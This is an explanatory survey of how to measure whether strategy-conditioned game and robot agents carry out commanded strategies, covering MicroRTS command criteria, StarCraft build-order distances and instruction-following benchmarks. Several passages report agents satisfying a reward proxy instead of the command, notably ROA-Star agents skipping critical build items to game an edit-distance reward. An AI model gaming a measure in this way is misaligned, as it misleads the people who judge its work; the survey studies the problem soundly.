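# Measuring whether strategy-conditioned agents carry out the strategy they are given

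## Agents that take strategy commands, and what it means to follow one

A strategy-conditioned agent is a trained game player that receives a strategy command along with its view of the game and should play accordingly. The command might specify an order in which to put up buildings, a mix of troops, a cautious or aggressive posture, or a place on the map to go to. One trained network can then play many strategies, and a person or another program can change its strategy without retraining it. *UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2025) lists automated playtesting and standing in for a disconnected player among the uses. Such uses depend on command fidelity, which is how closely the agent's behaviour matches the command. An agent can have very low command fidelity and still win most of its games.

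### Real-time strategy games

Much of the work on these agents uses real-time strategy games, in which players act simultaneously on one map instead of taking turns. MicroRTS is a minimal game of this kind made for research. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes its core loop, in which workers gather resources and build bases, which produce more workers, and barracks, which produce soldiers. Light soldiers are fast, take few resources to produce, and can catch ranged ones. Ranged soldiers outpace heavy ones and shoot them from a distance, and heavy soldiers take little damage from light ones. No army beats every other army, so the composition (the share of each unit type in the army produced) has to suit the opponent.

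*StarCraft* has the same structure on a far larger scale, and a player sees only what is near its own units. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) uses another small research game, MiniRTS. It divides the difficulty into low-level tactics, such as where each unit stands in a fight, and high-level strategy, such as which units to build and when to send them out. Commands mostly specify the strategy and leave the tactics to the agent.

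### Policies that read a command

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its actions. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of action a in game state s, and in the agents discussed here a neural network computes it. A reward is a number the designer assigns to events in the game. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network by trial and error to increase the total reward. For example, Leenders and colleagues give their MicroRTS agent 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss, and fractions of a point for harvesting, ordering buildings and soldiers, and attacking.

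A policy trained only to win tends to settle into one way of playing, its default behaviour. Cilan and Özgövde trained such a policy for their own small two-against-two game, and it converged on a style close to that of a player who mostly collects items. To get several strategies out of one network, the designer adds an input z that carries the command and writes the policy as π(a | s, z). The same state with a different z should now give different actions. Adding z does not guarantee this, because π(a | s, z) can still be the same for every z, which means the agent ignores the command.

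The command itself comes in several forms:

- A code vector is a list of numbers. Cilan and Özgövde use six, each between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.7 in one slot asks the player to get 70% of its points from eliminating opponents.
- A build order is the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units. AlphaStar, the *StarCraft II* agent of Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, can take the first 20 items of a human player's build order as its z.
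- A symbol is a word from a fixed vocabulary, such as OFFENSE or HEAVY. Leenders and colleagues have 16 of them, spread over four slots (economy, composition, military posture, workers), which makes 192 combinations.
- A map location names a place to go. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, divide the map of *Honor of Kings*, a five-against-five battle game, into 144 cells and send the agent to one of them.
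- A sentence is ordinary language, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine", from the MiniRTS games that Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, collected.

These forms differ in how much they specify, and the agent may receive less than the person expressed. In *Honor of Kings*, a human teammate can signal the agent to come and kill the dragon. Gao and colleagues pass on the location but replace the requested event with one selected by the agent's own policy, because writing a separate reward for every possible event would be impractical. So an agent that walks to the dragon and fights something else has followed the command it received.

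Code vectors also differ in what their numbers mean. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026), one number specifies the step length for a simulated walking humanoid. The paper's agent for the action game *Horizon Forbidden West* takes weights instead. A higher weight means the agent should use more close combat, but it doesn't specify how much. In *Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (2021), a coach network sends each player a strategy vector that is learned during training and has no predefined meaning. Training encourages each player to act so that an observer can identify the vector from the player's later behaviour.

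### Two ways of training, and why neither guarantees obedience

Imitation learning trains a network on recorded games. Each record has a label for the strategy it shows, and the network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the label. The label can be written during play. Hu and colleagues paired human players for 5,392 games, in which one player wrote instructions and the other was told to carry them out and not to try to win. Labels can also be added afterwards, as when Vinyals and colleagues extracted the build order from each replay.

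The other route is reinforcement learning with an added reward for following. In their main experiments Capobianco and colleagues write the reward as

r(s, a; θ) = r_task(s, a) + Σᵢ θᵢ · r_style,i(s, a),

where the style weights θ are also the command that the network reads. With all weights at zero only the task counts, and the agent shows its default style. Gao and colleagues add to the game reward, at each step, the distance to the commanded place before the step minus the distance after it. Leaving discounting aside, these terms cancel in pairs over a stretch of play, so that the bonus comes to the starting distance minus the final distance, and an agent that walks to the place and back again earns nothing for the trip.

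An agent trained by imitation may not use the commands it is given. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, trained a car on camera images plus commands such as "turn right at the next intersection", and noted that a network with the command as one more input "is not forced to take the commands into account". *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) makes the stronger claim that such networks often ignore the command after training. In the 2017 paper's simulated training town, however, the car with the plain command input reached its destination in 78% of episodes, against 20% for a car with no command, so it was clearly using the commands much of the time. A car whose command switched between separate branches of the network reached its destination in 88%.

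Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, prove why imitation leaves this gap. Their subject is robot arms that take spoken-style instructions, but the argument concerns only the recordings. Suppose that in the recordings the state s already gives the command away, so that z = g(s) for some function g. A robot hand halfway to the bowl is an example. A *StarCraft* player eight minutes in is probably another, since the buildings on the map show which build order the player chose. Now take any policy π and construct a second one that throws the command away and guesses it from the state:

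π̃(a | s, z) = π(a | s, g(s)).

On every recorded example in this region, z equals g(s), so the two policies output the same probabilities and get the same training loss. They differ only when someone issues a command that the state does not suggest. The recordings contain no such case, so more recordings of the same kind would not help distinguish the two policies.

This shows that a policy can ignore the command without being penalized in training, not that training must produce a policy that does so. For the second step, Li and colleagues rely on the known tendency of deep networks to use the simplest sufficient cue, and on experiments. Two widely used robot policies followed a changed instruction in 80 of 80 trials when it came at the start, but in only 2 of 80 when it came 15 control steps later, well before the gripper had touched anything. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*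 (2026), a fine-tuned robot policy still reached for the usual fruit in all 10 episodes when its instruction named a different one.

Reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the agent to follow z, since a policy that ignores z forgoes any reward for following it that its default behaviour does not happen to earn. Capobianco and colleagues' agent, which fights machines in *Horizon Forbidden West*, switched weapons on request in under a second on average, even though each training episode had kept to one style throughout. But the agent maximises its total reward, and the reward for following is only one part of that. Suppose a win is worth 10 points, a loss nothing and obedience 1 point, and an order to attack would lower the chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.6. Ignoring the order earns 8 points on average and obeying it earns 7. If obedience were worth 3 points, obeying would earn 9, so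 whether the agent obeys depends on the size of the bonus the designer chooses.

Increasing the bonus does not help when the agent's default behaviour already satisfies the command. The agent then gets the reward whether or not the network uses z, so no update trains it to use z. It is also hard to define a command like "attack" in code. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, which aims for an agent that wins while strictly following human commands, describes a precise reward for such commands as extremely hard to derive, because they are abstract and many different behaviours would count as valid. The designer therefore ends up rewarding a proxy for the command, and the agent learns to satisfy that proxy.

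### Agents that switch between scripts

An older design avoids the problem by scripting the execution instead of learning it. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (Gehring, Ju and colleagues, 2018) describes a *StarCraft: Brood War* bot with 25 build orders, each a set of hand-written rules for which units to make, when to expand to new bases and whether to attack. Every five seconds, a network estimates the chance of winning under each build order that suits the opponent's faction, and the bot switches if another build order's estimate is at least 0.01 higher.

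Here the script fixes which build the bot attempts. If the network picks build order 12, the rules of build order 12 run, and no learned layer in between could disregard the choice. The attempt can still fail because the bot plays badly or the opponent interferes, for example by killing the workers who were to put up the next building. Since the bot always attempts the chosen build, it made sense for Gehring and colleagues to judge the system by win rate alone (the share of games won against stated opponents). The win rate rose from 0.79 without switching to between 0.88 and 0.89 against the bots used in training. For a strategy-conditioned agent, a similar figure would not show whether the agent ever played the chosen strategy. The drawback of scripts, as Leenders and colleagues point out, is that they cannot match learned policies in controlling individual units.

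### Three questions about one command

Asking whether a learned agent follows a command involves three questions that can have different answers. Did the agent's behaviour meet the criterion, the measurable condition for counting a command as carried out? Did the command cause that behaviour? Did it help the agent win?

Suppose a hypothetical agent accepts two commands, ATTACK and DEFEND. An observer judges each command over a window, here the two minutes of play after the command is given. ATTACK counts as carried out if more than half the agent's army is in the opponent's half of the map when the window ends. DEFEND counts as carried out otherwise. The observer saves 100 mid-game positions from games against one opponent and resumes play from each position three times: with no command, with ATTACK and with DEFEND.

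| Command | Army in opponent's half | Army at home | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| ATTACK | 90 | 10 | 70 |
| DEFEND | 40 | 60 | 45 |

The success rate is the share of judged windows in which the behaviour met the criterion. It is 90% for ATTACK and 60% for DEFEND. The response is the change in behaviour from issuing one command instead of another in the same situation. Compared with giving no order, the response to ATTACK is zero, because the army goes forward just as often without the command. The response to DEFEND is 50 percentage points, because the share of windows with the army at home rises from 10% to 60%. The agent therefore acts on DEFEND but not on ATTACK, even though ATTACK has the higher success rate.

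Real systems show the same pattern. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested driving models by running each scene twice with opposite instructions, such as turning left and going straight on, both safe and possible. A car that always turns left passes every request for a left turn. Of the successful runs by the main systems in the simulator, 93.2% had no successful counterpart under the opposite instruction. That figure does not separate cars that ignored the other instruction from cars that responded to it but failed to carry it out. In either case, the original success is weak evidence that the car was following the instruction. In MicroRTS, Leenders and colleagues found that their agent met the criterion for OFFENSE in 79% of judged windows in training, although in a controlled comparison the order did not move the army forward.

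Following a command is separate from winning. The invented agent wins 25 fewer games in 100 under DEFEND, but an agent that stays at home when given that command is still more obedient than one that doesn't. Whether losing those games is a fault depends on what the commands are for. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* aims for an agent that follows even a poor command, whereas a program that picks commands in order to win would stop issuing DEFEND against this opponent. The same command might gain games against an opponent who attacks early. The 70 wins under ATTACK can't be credited to the command, since the agent also wins 70 without it.

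## Turning a command into a test that can be passed or failed

Someone has to write the criterion for each command, and the success rate depends on how they write it. The invented ATTACK criterion looked at where the army stood, and one based on damage to enemy buildings could give a very different rate for the same games. Leenders and colleagues published their rules for every command their MicroRTS agent accepts, down to the thresholds. The agent always has four commands in force, one from each slot:

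| Slot | Commands |
|---|---|
| Economy | STABILIZE, GROW, HOLD, DOUBLE_BARRACKS |
| Composition | LIGHT, HEAVY, RANGED, LIGHT_HEAVY, LIGHT_RANGED, HEAVY_RANGED |
| Military posture | OFFENSE, DEFENSE, SPLIT, FLANK |
| Workers | ECON_ONLY, HARASS |

A second program, the strategist, chooses the commands during play. Each command opens a window, which ends in success, in failure, or in a timeout if the deadline passes with neither. The game runs in ticks, at most 2,000 per game. These are the rules for four of the commands, where "new" means since the window opened:

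| Command | May be issued | Success | Failure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RANGED | Always | At least three new soldiers, at least 75% of them ranged | At least three new soldiers, more than 30% of them other types | 700 to 800 ticks |
| GROW | Always | At least one more living worker than when the window opened | A first move from one barracks to two without a DOUBLE_BARRACKS order | 300 ticks |
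| OFFENSE | With at least one soldier | Army in "offensive mode" on at least 50% of evaluable ticks | None | 600 evaluable ticks |
| HARASS | With at least four workers | A worker in the opponent's half for 40 evaluable checks in a row | None | 240 evaluable ticks |

A tick is evaluable for OFFENSE if the agent has at least one soldier, and for HARASS if it has at least one worker.

### What the rule observes

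The RANGED rule counts only soldiers who appear after the order. An agent that has ten light soldiers and then trains three ranged ones passes, although only 23% of its army is ranged. That seems fair, since the agent cannot convert the soldiers it already has. The count is based on increases in the number of living soldiers of each type, so it misses a new soldier who appears just as another of the same type dies, and it includes soldiers whose training began before the order.

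The rule is also stricter than a 75% threshold sounds. When the third new soldier appears, the window ends in success if all three are ranged. Otherwise, other types make up at least 33% of the new soldiers and the window ends in failure. A share of exactly 75% is possible only if the third and fourth soldiers appear on the same tick. RANGED therefore usually tests only whether the next three soldiers are all ranged, regardless of what the agent does with them afterwards.

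An agent passes GROW if it has more workers at the second count than at the first. A gain of one worker is enough, and a gain of five gets the same result. An agent that trains two workers but loses two to the opponent does not pass. The test does not check whether new workers gather anything.

For OFFENSE, the program sorts soldiers by position. A soldier is offensive if it is near an enemy target the agent has observed, and defensive if it is near the agent's own bases, barracks or workers. Soldiers about equally far from both, and at least five tiles away, are idle. With o and d for the offensive and defensive shares of the army, offensive mode requires

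o + d ≥ 0.40, o ≥ 0.55 and o ≥ d.

The middle condition implies the other two, because the shares cannot add up to more than 1, so if o is at least 0.55, d is at most 0.45. OFFENSE therefore requires only that 55% of the soldiers be near the enemy on half of the evaluable ticks, whether or not they fire. If raiders count as enemy targets, soldiers fighting them off close to home could also count as offensive.

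Of all the commands, HARASS has the test that differs most from what its name suggests. Leenders and colleagues state that it measures forward presence rather than attacks. A worker that crosses the middle of the map and stands still for 40 checks passes, and the rule as written does not require it to be the same worker throughout. The extra reward for following HARASS is also given for having a worker in the opponent's half, so it gives the agent no reason to attack anything once there. Position is easy to read from the game state, whereas a rule for real harassment would have to define which harm counts, whether hits, kills, or resources the opponent failed to collect.

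### The window and its deadline

Some commands need a deadline because without one they could never be failed, or never be passed. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study what an observer can conclude about a running system from the part seen so far. If the system is required to reach a good state eventually, the observer can confirm this as soon as the state occurs but can never refute it, because the state might still come. The reverse is true of a requirement that a bad state never occurs, which the observer can refute but never confirm. In both cases, the requirement has no truth value until the deciding event occurs.

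GROW is an "eventually" command, so without a deadline, an agent that trained no workers would never fail. HOLD is a "never" command that forbids training workers except to replace losses, so no agent could pass it unless the test window ends. Leenders and colleagues count HOLD as a success after 140 ticks without forbidden production, provided a base or barracks survives. A command measured by share of time, such as OFFENSE, needs an end before an agent can either pass or fail, because later play can always raise or lower the share.

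The length of the window is a practical choice. Leenders and colleagues allow 1,200 ticks for DOUBLE_BARRACKS, which involves saving up and building, but only 240 for HARASS. Human play can also guide the choice. Gao and colleagues allow 20 seconds for an order in *Honor of Kings*, in which time people usually complete about 80% of theirs. A short window penalises an agent that obeys slowly, while a long one gives the agent more time to satisfy the command by doing what it would have done anyway.

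If the strategist repeats a command while its window is open, the window keeps its original deadline. Otherwise, the strategist could prevent every timeout by repeating commands often enough. A different command opens a new window in its own slot and does not affect the other three slots.

Because a window closes as soon as the agent meets the criterion, a success may cover only a short stretch of play. Posture commands need at least 50 evaluable ticks, so an army that spends 25 of the first 50 in offensive mode has carried out OFFENSE and can then retreat without affecting the score. Composition windows restart automatically after a success, while other commands go unmeasured until the strategist issues them again. Leenders and colleagues therefore treat a success as evidence that the agent obeyed during one window, not for the rest of the game.

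### When the command may be issued, and what counts as failure

An order to attack makes sense only if the agent has an army, so OFFENSE requires one soldier, SPLIT (part of the army forward, part at home) two, and FLANK four. STABILIZE, an order to repair the economy, is available only if the agent has no base, no barracks, or fewer than four workers. If the strategist picks a command whose precondition is not met, the system substitutes another, such as ECON_ONLY for HARASS, and switches back once the original command's precondition is met.

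These preconditions keep impossible orders out of the score, but they also narrow what it measures. The HARASS success rate covers only orders given to an agent with at least four workers, so it does not show how the agent would respond with two. An agent that rarely reaches four workers could still have a high HARASS rate.

A related problem is that the agent may already satisfy a command when it is issued. For STABILIZE and DOUBLE_BARRACKS, measurement starts only once something has deteriorated and the agent has to restore it. Leenders and colleagues describe no such rule for OFFENSE. If the army is already at the enemy's base when the order is given, the agent can pass by keeping it there.

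An agent fails a command only if it does something the command prohibits; running out of time counts as a timeout. OFFENSE and HARASS have no failure condition, so an agent that ignores them can only time out. ECON_ONLY, which keeps workers on economic tasks, fails if more than 5% of the workers attack more than six tiles from the agent's own structures. With fewer than 20 workers, one worker is more than 5%, so a single distant attack causes a failure. The success rate treats failures and timeouts alike, but they are worth reporting separately because, unlike failures, many timeouts may mean that the agent is slow or the deadline is tight.

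### From windows to a rate

With S successes, F failures and T timeouts, the success rate is

S / (S + F + T).

The success rate excludes windows that end early because the strategist changed the command or the game finished. If a command has 60 successes, 10 failures, 10 timeouts and 20 interrupted windows, its success rate is 60/80 = 0.75. Counting the interrupted windows as failures would give 60/100 = 0.60, and counting them as successes would give 80/100 = 0.80.

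Leaving out the interrupted windows follows the logic of Amjad and colleagues, since an interrupted window is neither a success nor a failure. But using 0.75 as the rate for all 100 windows assumes that the interrupted ones would have succeeded as often as the rest, 15 times in 20. That is doubtful if the strategist tends to drop commands that are going badly, because most of the interrupted windows would then have ended in failure. The error can also go the other way. In six later test games against a bot called *droplet*, the agent met the criterion for HEAVY in only three because games ended too soon, although every soldier it produced was of the ordered type. If a study publishes all four counts, readers can work out the range, which here is 0.60 to 0.80.

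### Averaging over commands

Suppose the strategist issues one command in 900 of 1,000 windows and another in the remaining 100. The agent succeeds in 96% of the windows with the first command and 30% of those with the second. Overall, it succeeds in 864 + 30 = 894 windows, a rate of 0.89, but the average of the two commands' success rates is (0.96 + 0.30)/2 = 0.63.

The same problem arises when evaluating classifiers in machine learning. The micro average gives every item equal weight, and the macro average gives every class equal weight. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 100 items in three classes, where a classifier gets 80 right but finds only half of the items in one class. Its micro-averaged recall (the share of items it labels correctly) is 80.0%, and its macro-averaged recall is 74.4%.

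The 0.89 is the chance that a command succeeds when commands come in that mix. If the strategist reversed the mix, the same agent would score 0.37. The 0.63 does not depend on the mix, so it is better for judging how much of the vocabulary the agent can carry out. But it may rely on few windows for a rare command. Three successes in ten windows give a rate of 0.30, but they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.60.

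The mix of commands can be very uneven. In the 1,200 games Leenders and colleagues used to evaluate the whole system, the strategist kept the posture slot on DEFENSE throughout, so an average over posture windows from those games would measure only DEFENSE. In training, they avoided this problem by setting a separate target of 0.8 for each of the 16 commands. By the end of training, all 16 rates were between 0.75 and 1.00.

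Even separate rates don't show which command the agent obeys best, because some tests are easier to pass. DEFENSE requires the right posture on 60% of evaluable ticks, OFFENSE on 50%, SPLIT on 40% and FLANK on 30%. The agent's final training rate was 0.92 for FLANK and 0.79 for OFFENSE, but FLANK's lower threshold could explain some or all of that difference.

### Reaching the end state and doing it in the manner asked

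A command can specify a result, a method, or both. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for robots that take instructions in ordinary language. If a robot is told to put a carrot on a plate, grasping it by its green end, the carrot being on the plate is the result and the grasp is the method. Checking only whether the carrot is on the plate doesn't show whether the robot grasped it as instructed.

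Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboInF*, built a benchmark around this gap, using a simulated two-armed robot. Their instructions contain three kinds of condition:

- Goal selection specifies which object, destination or part to operate, such as the left switch.
- Procedural adherence covers the arm to use, the route, the type of motion, the number of repetitions and the order of operations.
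- Fine-grained specifications set details such as an angle, an orientation or the place to touch.

A single game order can specify a goal, a procedure and a quantity, as in "Take the northern base, but build a second barracks first, and bring an army that is 70% ranged."

The benchmark has eight tasks. Each starting scene has six to twelve instructions, and the robot attempts each one from the same initial state. Programs then check the simulator's records of positions, contacts and events. T is 1 if the robot reaches the end state, F is 1 if it satisfies every condition in the instruction, and joint success J is 1 only if both are. Guo and colleagues kept a scene only if a scripted expert could carry out all of its instructions, and 566 of 1,006 candidate scenes passed. This filter serves as a precondition by guaranteeing that every instruction is feasible, but it also restricts the results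 to scenes the expert could handle.

They trained four robot policies on 2,520 demonstrations. They also tested two general AI models without any such training, which chose from a fixed set of robot skills. Each system attempted 861 test episodes, and the averages give the eight tasks equal weight:

| System | Trained on the demonstrations | End state reached (T) | End state and all conditions (J) |
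|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 79.3% | 52.4% |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 77.9% | 42.2% |
| OpenWAM | Yes | 70.0% | 34.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Yes | 20.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | 28.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | No | 14.7% | 8.2% |

On some tasks the two rates differ widely. When told to hold a bottle in a given pose and shake it three times in a given way, OpenWAM finished with the bottle in the right pose in every episode but never satisfied the full instruction. The block-sorting task is closest to a build order, because every sequence leads to the same final arrangement. LingBot-VA produced that arrangement in 67.6% of episodes but did so in the requested order in 34.3%.

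The gap between T and J also depends on where the designers drew the line between end state and manner. When the task is to place a fan facing a given direction, T includes the direction, and T and J are equal for every system. If Guo and colleagues had classed the direction as a detail of execution, T would probably have been higher and a gap would have appeared, even if the robots had behaved the same way.

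A joint rate also needs to be compared with the score of a robot that ignores part of the instruction. In one task, the robot carries a bottle past a divider, and the six instructions combine two arms with three routes. A robot that always delivered the bottle with the instructed arm but took the same route every time would have a joint rate (J) of 33.3%. π0.5 delivered the bottle in every episode, and its J of 45.6% was only 12.3 percentage points above that baseline.

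Park and colleagues make the comparison more directly in their own benchmark, reporting task success and then the share of successful episodes in which the robot followed the instruction. When the task was to grasp a carrot by one of its two ends, the publicly available models succeeded in 55.0% of episodes and held the requested end in 54.5% of those. Each end is the right one in half of the episodes, so a robot that ignored the instruction would be expected to score 50% on the second figure. Multiplying the two figures gives a joint rate of about 30%, which might be mistaken for partial obedience. In another task, an invisible barrier blocks one side of the carrot and the instruction gives the open side. In every successful episode the gripper passed over the barrier, so none followed the instruction.

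It is easy to underestimate how much harder a test becomes when it requires all conditions at once. Leenders and colleagues score their four slots separately. If an agent carried out each of its four current commands 80% of the time, it might carry out all four together anywhere from 20% to 80% of the time, or 41% (0.8⁴) if the slots were independent. Someone who wants a ranged army that attacks while the workers stay home cares about the joint rate, which can't be calculated from the separate rates alone.

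### Judging a unit, an agent or a team

One MicroRTS network controls every unit on its side, so the rules have to combine the behaviour of many units into one result. A single worker in the opponent's half is enough for HARASS, a single worker attacking far from home is usually enough to break ECON_ONLY, and OFFENSE depends on a share of the army. Research on human groups uses similar categories, which come from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. *The pivotal role of social identification in explaining authentic leadership’s effect* defines a disjunctive task as one where the best member determines the result, a conjunctive task as one where the weakest member does, and an additive task as one that needs everyone's contribution.

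In an additive measure, a high level in one person can make up for a low level in another, a limitation that *Effects of Team Emotional Authenticity on Virtual Team Performance* points out in its own team averages. The same happens when several agents share an army. Suppose one of five agents sends all 25 of its soldiers forward, while the other four keep five soldiers each at home. Then 25 of the 45 soldiers (55.6%) are near the enemy, and the team counts as being in offensive mode although four of its five members are defending.

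Some commands make sense only for a whole team. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) describes its simulated teams' tactics with team statistics. Under the short-passing style "Tiki-Taka", for instance, a team has the most possession and attempts the most passes. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) measures division of labour as the share of time in which exactly one player on a team, no matter which, is within two metres of the ball. In the *Honor of Kings* system, by contrast, each agent selects its own command, so the natural test is whether that agent went where its command sent it.

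The choice of level can reverse the verdict. Suppose five agents receive an order to keep two members forward and three at home, with A and B attacking and C, D and E defending. An observer divides the window into five equal stretches:

| Agent and role | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Stretches in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attack | forward | home | forward | home | home | 2 |
| B, attack | forward | home | home | forward | home | 2 |
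| C, defend | home | forward | home | forward | home | 3 |
| D, defend | home | forward | home | home | forward | 3 |
| E, defend | home | home | forward | home | forward | 3 |
| Total forward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | |

The team total matches the order in all five stretches, a score of 100%. Individually, the agents are in their assigned roles in 13 of 25 cases, or 52%. If carrying out a role means keeping to it for at least four of the five stretches, no agent does. Assigning the roles differently would not help, because each agent spends two stretches forward and three at home.

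Whether this team disobeyed depends on the order. "Keep two players forward" lets the members take turns, so the team total is the right test. If the order names A and B, taking turns breaks it, and only a check on each agent would reveal the problem. Team results and individual behavior can also differ when language models work on a question together, each with an assigned role. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) scored each member by how closely its output resembled its role description, and found that a team's accuracy and its members' adherence to their roles could diverge.

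## Measuring the distance between the ordered and the executed build

A pass-or-fail rule works for an order such as HARASS, but requiring an agent to match all 20 items of a build order would treat one misplaced building the same as a completely different opening. A distance measures how much the executed build differs from the ordered one, with zero for a perfect match.

### AlphaStar's strategy code

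In *StarCraft II* this approach goes back to AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues extracted a code z from each human replay. It consists of the 20-item build order and what they call cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present at some point in the game. During reinforcement learning, the main agents received a randomly drawn z and a reward based on how closely their play matched it. The reward used edit distance for the build order and Hamming distance for the statistics.

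Edit distance is the smallest number of single-item changes that turns one sequence into another, where a change inserts, deletes or replaces one item. Let a be the ordered sequence and b the executed one, and let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i items of a and the first j items of b. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + [aᵢ ≠ bⱼ] },

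where the bracket is 0 if the two items are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to an item the agent skipped, an item it added, and a pair that either matches or counts as a replacement. A program fills in a table of these values from the shortest sequences upwards and reads the answer from the last cell.

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two lists of equal length differ. Yekun (2019) writes it as a single line of code in notes on AlphaStar. Applied to the statistics, it counts the entries that differ between the two games. If each entry records only whether something was present, the distance is the number of things that appeared in only one of the games.

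The reward for matching the build order, like each of the other types of reward, was active only 25% of the time. Vinyals and colleagues used z mainly to make the agent explore during training. An agent that has learned to fight with ground troops does worse when it first tries aircraft, and it would almost never find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well. Human build orders keep the agent trying such strategies. In a simplified training setup, adding z raised the agent's internal strength rating from 1,400 to 1,540.

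That is evidence about strength, not command fidelity. The games that earned AlphaStar its Grandmaster rating on the public server don't measure command fidelity either, because Vinyals and colleagues entered the unconditional policy, which receives no z and picks its own strategy. They also trained 17 agents, each with z fixed to one unusual strategy such as early flying units, and used them as test opponents for the main agents. The article, its methods section and its extended data give no success rate or average distance for how well any of these agents followed z.

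### What the distances count

Suppose the order is Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator, Cybernetics Core, Gateway, Stargate. These are buildings of the Protoss, one of the three factions in *StarCraft*. Gateways produce ground soldiers and a Stargate produces combat aircraft. A Robotics Facility, which is not in the order, produces heavier ground units. The table adds a third measure, Manhattan distance, which sums the differences between how many of each item the order lists and how many the agent built.

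| What the agent builds | Edit distance | Hamming distance (present or not) | Manhattan distance (counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ordered build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ordered build, four minutes late | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The second Gateway right after the first | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One Gateway instead of two | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A Robotics Facility instead of the Stargate | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Building the second Gateway early adds two edits, because the shortest repair deletes it from its early position and inserts it later. The agent still ends up with everything it needs for an air attack. Replacing the Stargate adds only one edit, although the agent can no longer produce combat aircraft. So by edit distance, the build that abandons the strategy is closer to the order than the build that rearranges it.

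Hamming distance ranks these two the other way round, since it ignores sequence and detects both the missing Stargate and the unexpected Robotics Facility. But it doesn't detect that the second Gateway is missing, and it treats an army with one soldier of a type the same as an army with fifty. It also covers the whole game, so a Stargate added in the final minute counts as present. Manhattan distance detects the missing Gateway but also ignores the order of construction.

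None of the three measures detects a four-minute delay, which could ruin a plan to attack before the opponent has defences. An evaluator could report the average delay of the matched items alongside the distance. It is harder to account for how important each item is. An evaluator could count a missing Stargate as five edits instead of one, but someone would have to decide which items each strategy depends on.

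Another problem is that games that end early can inflate the edit distance. If an agent follows a 20-item order perfectly but wins after 12 items, the distance is 8. Comparing only the first 12 items gives 0, which is fairer to the agent but assumes that it would have kept to the order. As with the interrupted windows in MicroRTS, a study can avoid choosing between the two measures by reporting how many games ended before the build was complete.

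### How later agents used the code

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt much of AlphaStar's method with far less computing power and tracked the edit distance during training. Its agent plays the Zerg faction and has a similar z. The paper used Manhattan distance for the second part, which equals Hamming distance when every entry is 0 or 1.

The average distance between ordered and executed build orders fell while the agent was imitating human games, then rose during reinforcement learning. It rose even though the agent received the edit-distance reward 25% of the time and was penalized, in the first four minutes of each game, for departing from the policy it had learned by imitation. Han and colleagues then tried a two-day run with the rewards always on. The distance stayed roughly level, but the agent improved much more slowly against its own past versions and the game's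 built-in opponents. That run also used a simpler scheme for choosing training opponents, so the rewards may not account for all of the slowdown. Han and colleagues went back to 25% and found that giving the finished main agent different codes did not change its strategy much.

They also could not tell from the 2019 article whether AlphaStar still followed z at the end of its training. Its games against people can't answer this, because it played them without a z. In the replays they examined, its Zerg agent produced only four types of unit besides workers and the like when playing other Zerg players: Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. It might still have followed a z that specified other units.

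In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues used this distance to guide training. Their agent, ROA-Star, trained on 193 codes from human games. For each code, the system kept a running average of the main agent's win rate and of the edit distance between the ordered and executed builds, which they call execution deviation. If the agent rarely wins with a code, the strategy may be poor or the agent may be failing to carry it out, and the deviation helps show which. The system then assigned the codes with the highest deviation to separate agents, to learn those neglected strategies and use them to find weaknesses in the main agent.

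For these difficult codes, Huang and colleagues found that agents could easily exploit the edit-distance reward by producing the common military units in the order and skipping the critical items. For example, one of their build orders has 20 items, including a Dark Shrine and two Dark Templars, cloaked soldiers that a player cannot train without the Shrine. An agent that replaced all three with Stalkers, a standard Protoss soldier, would be only three edits away from the order, even though it would have none of the cloaked soldiers.

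Huang and colleagues therefore changed the reward for the separate agents. An agent earns a reward for each correct item until its first mistake, and nothing for later items. An extra training signal pushes it towards the item it got wrong. They compared the two rewards by execution precision, which measures how often the agent executes the nth item correctly once it has executed the first n − 1 items correctly. They reported the precision of the last item for six difficult builds of 16 to 20 items, after 400 million training steps. It was 0 for all six with AlphaStar's reward and between 0.50 and 0.80 with the new training.

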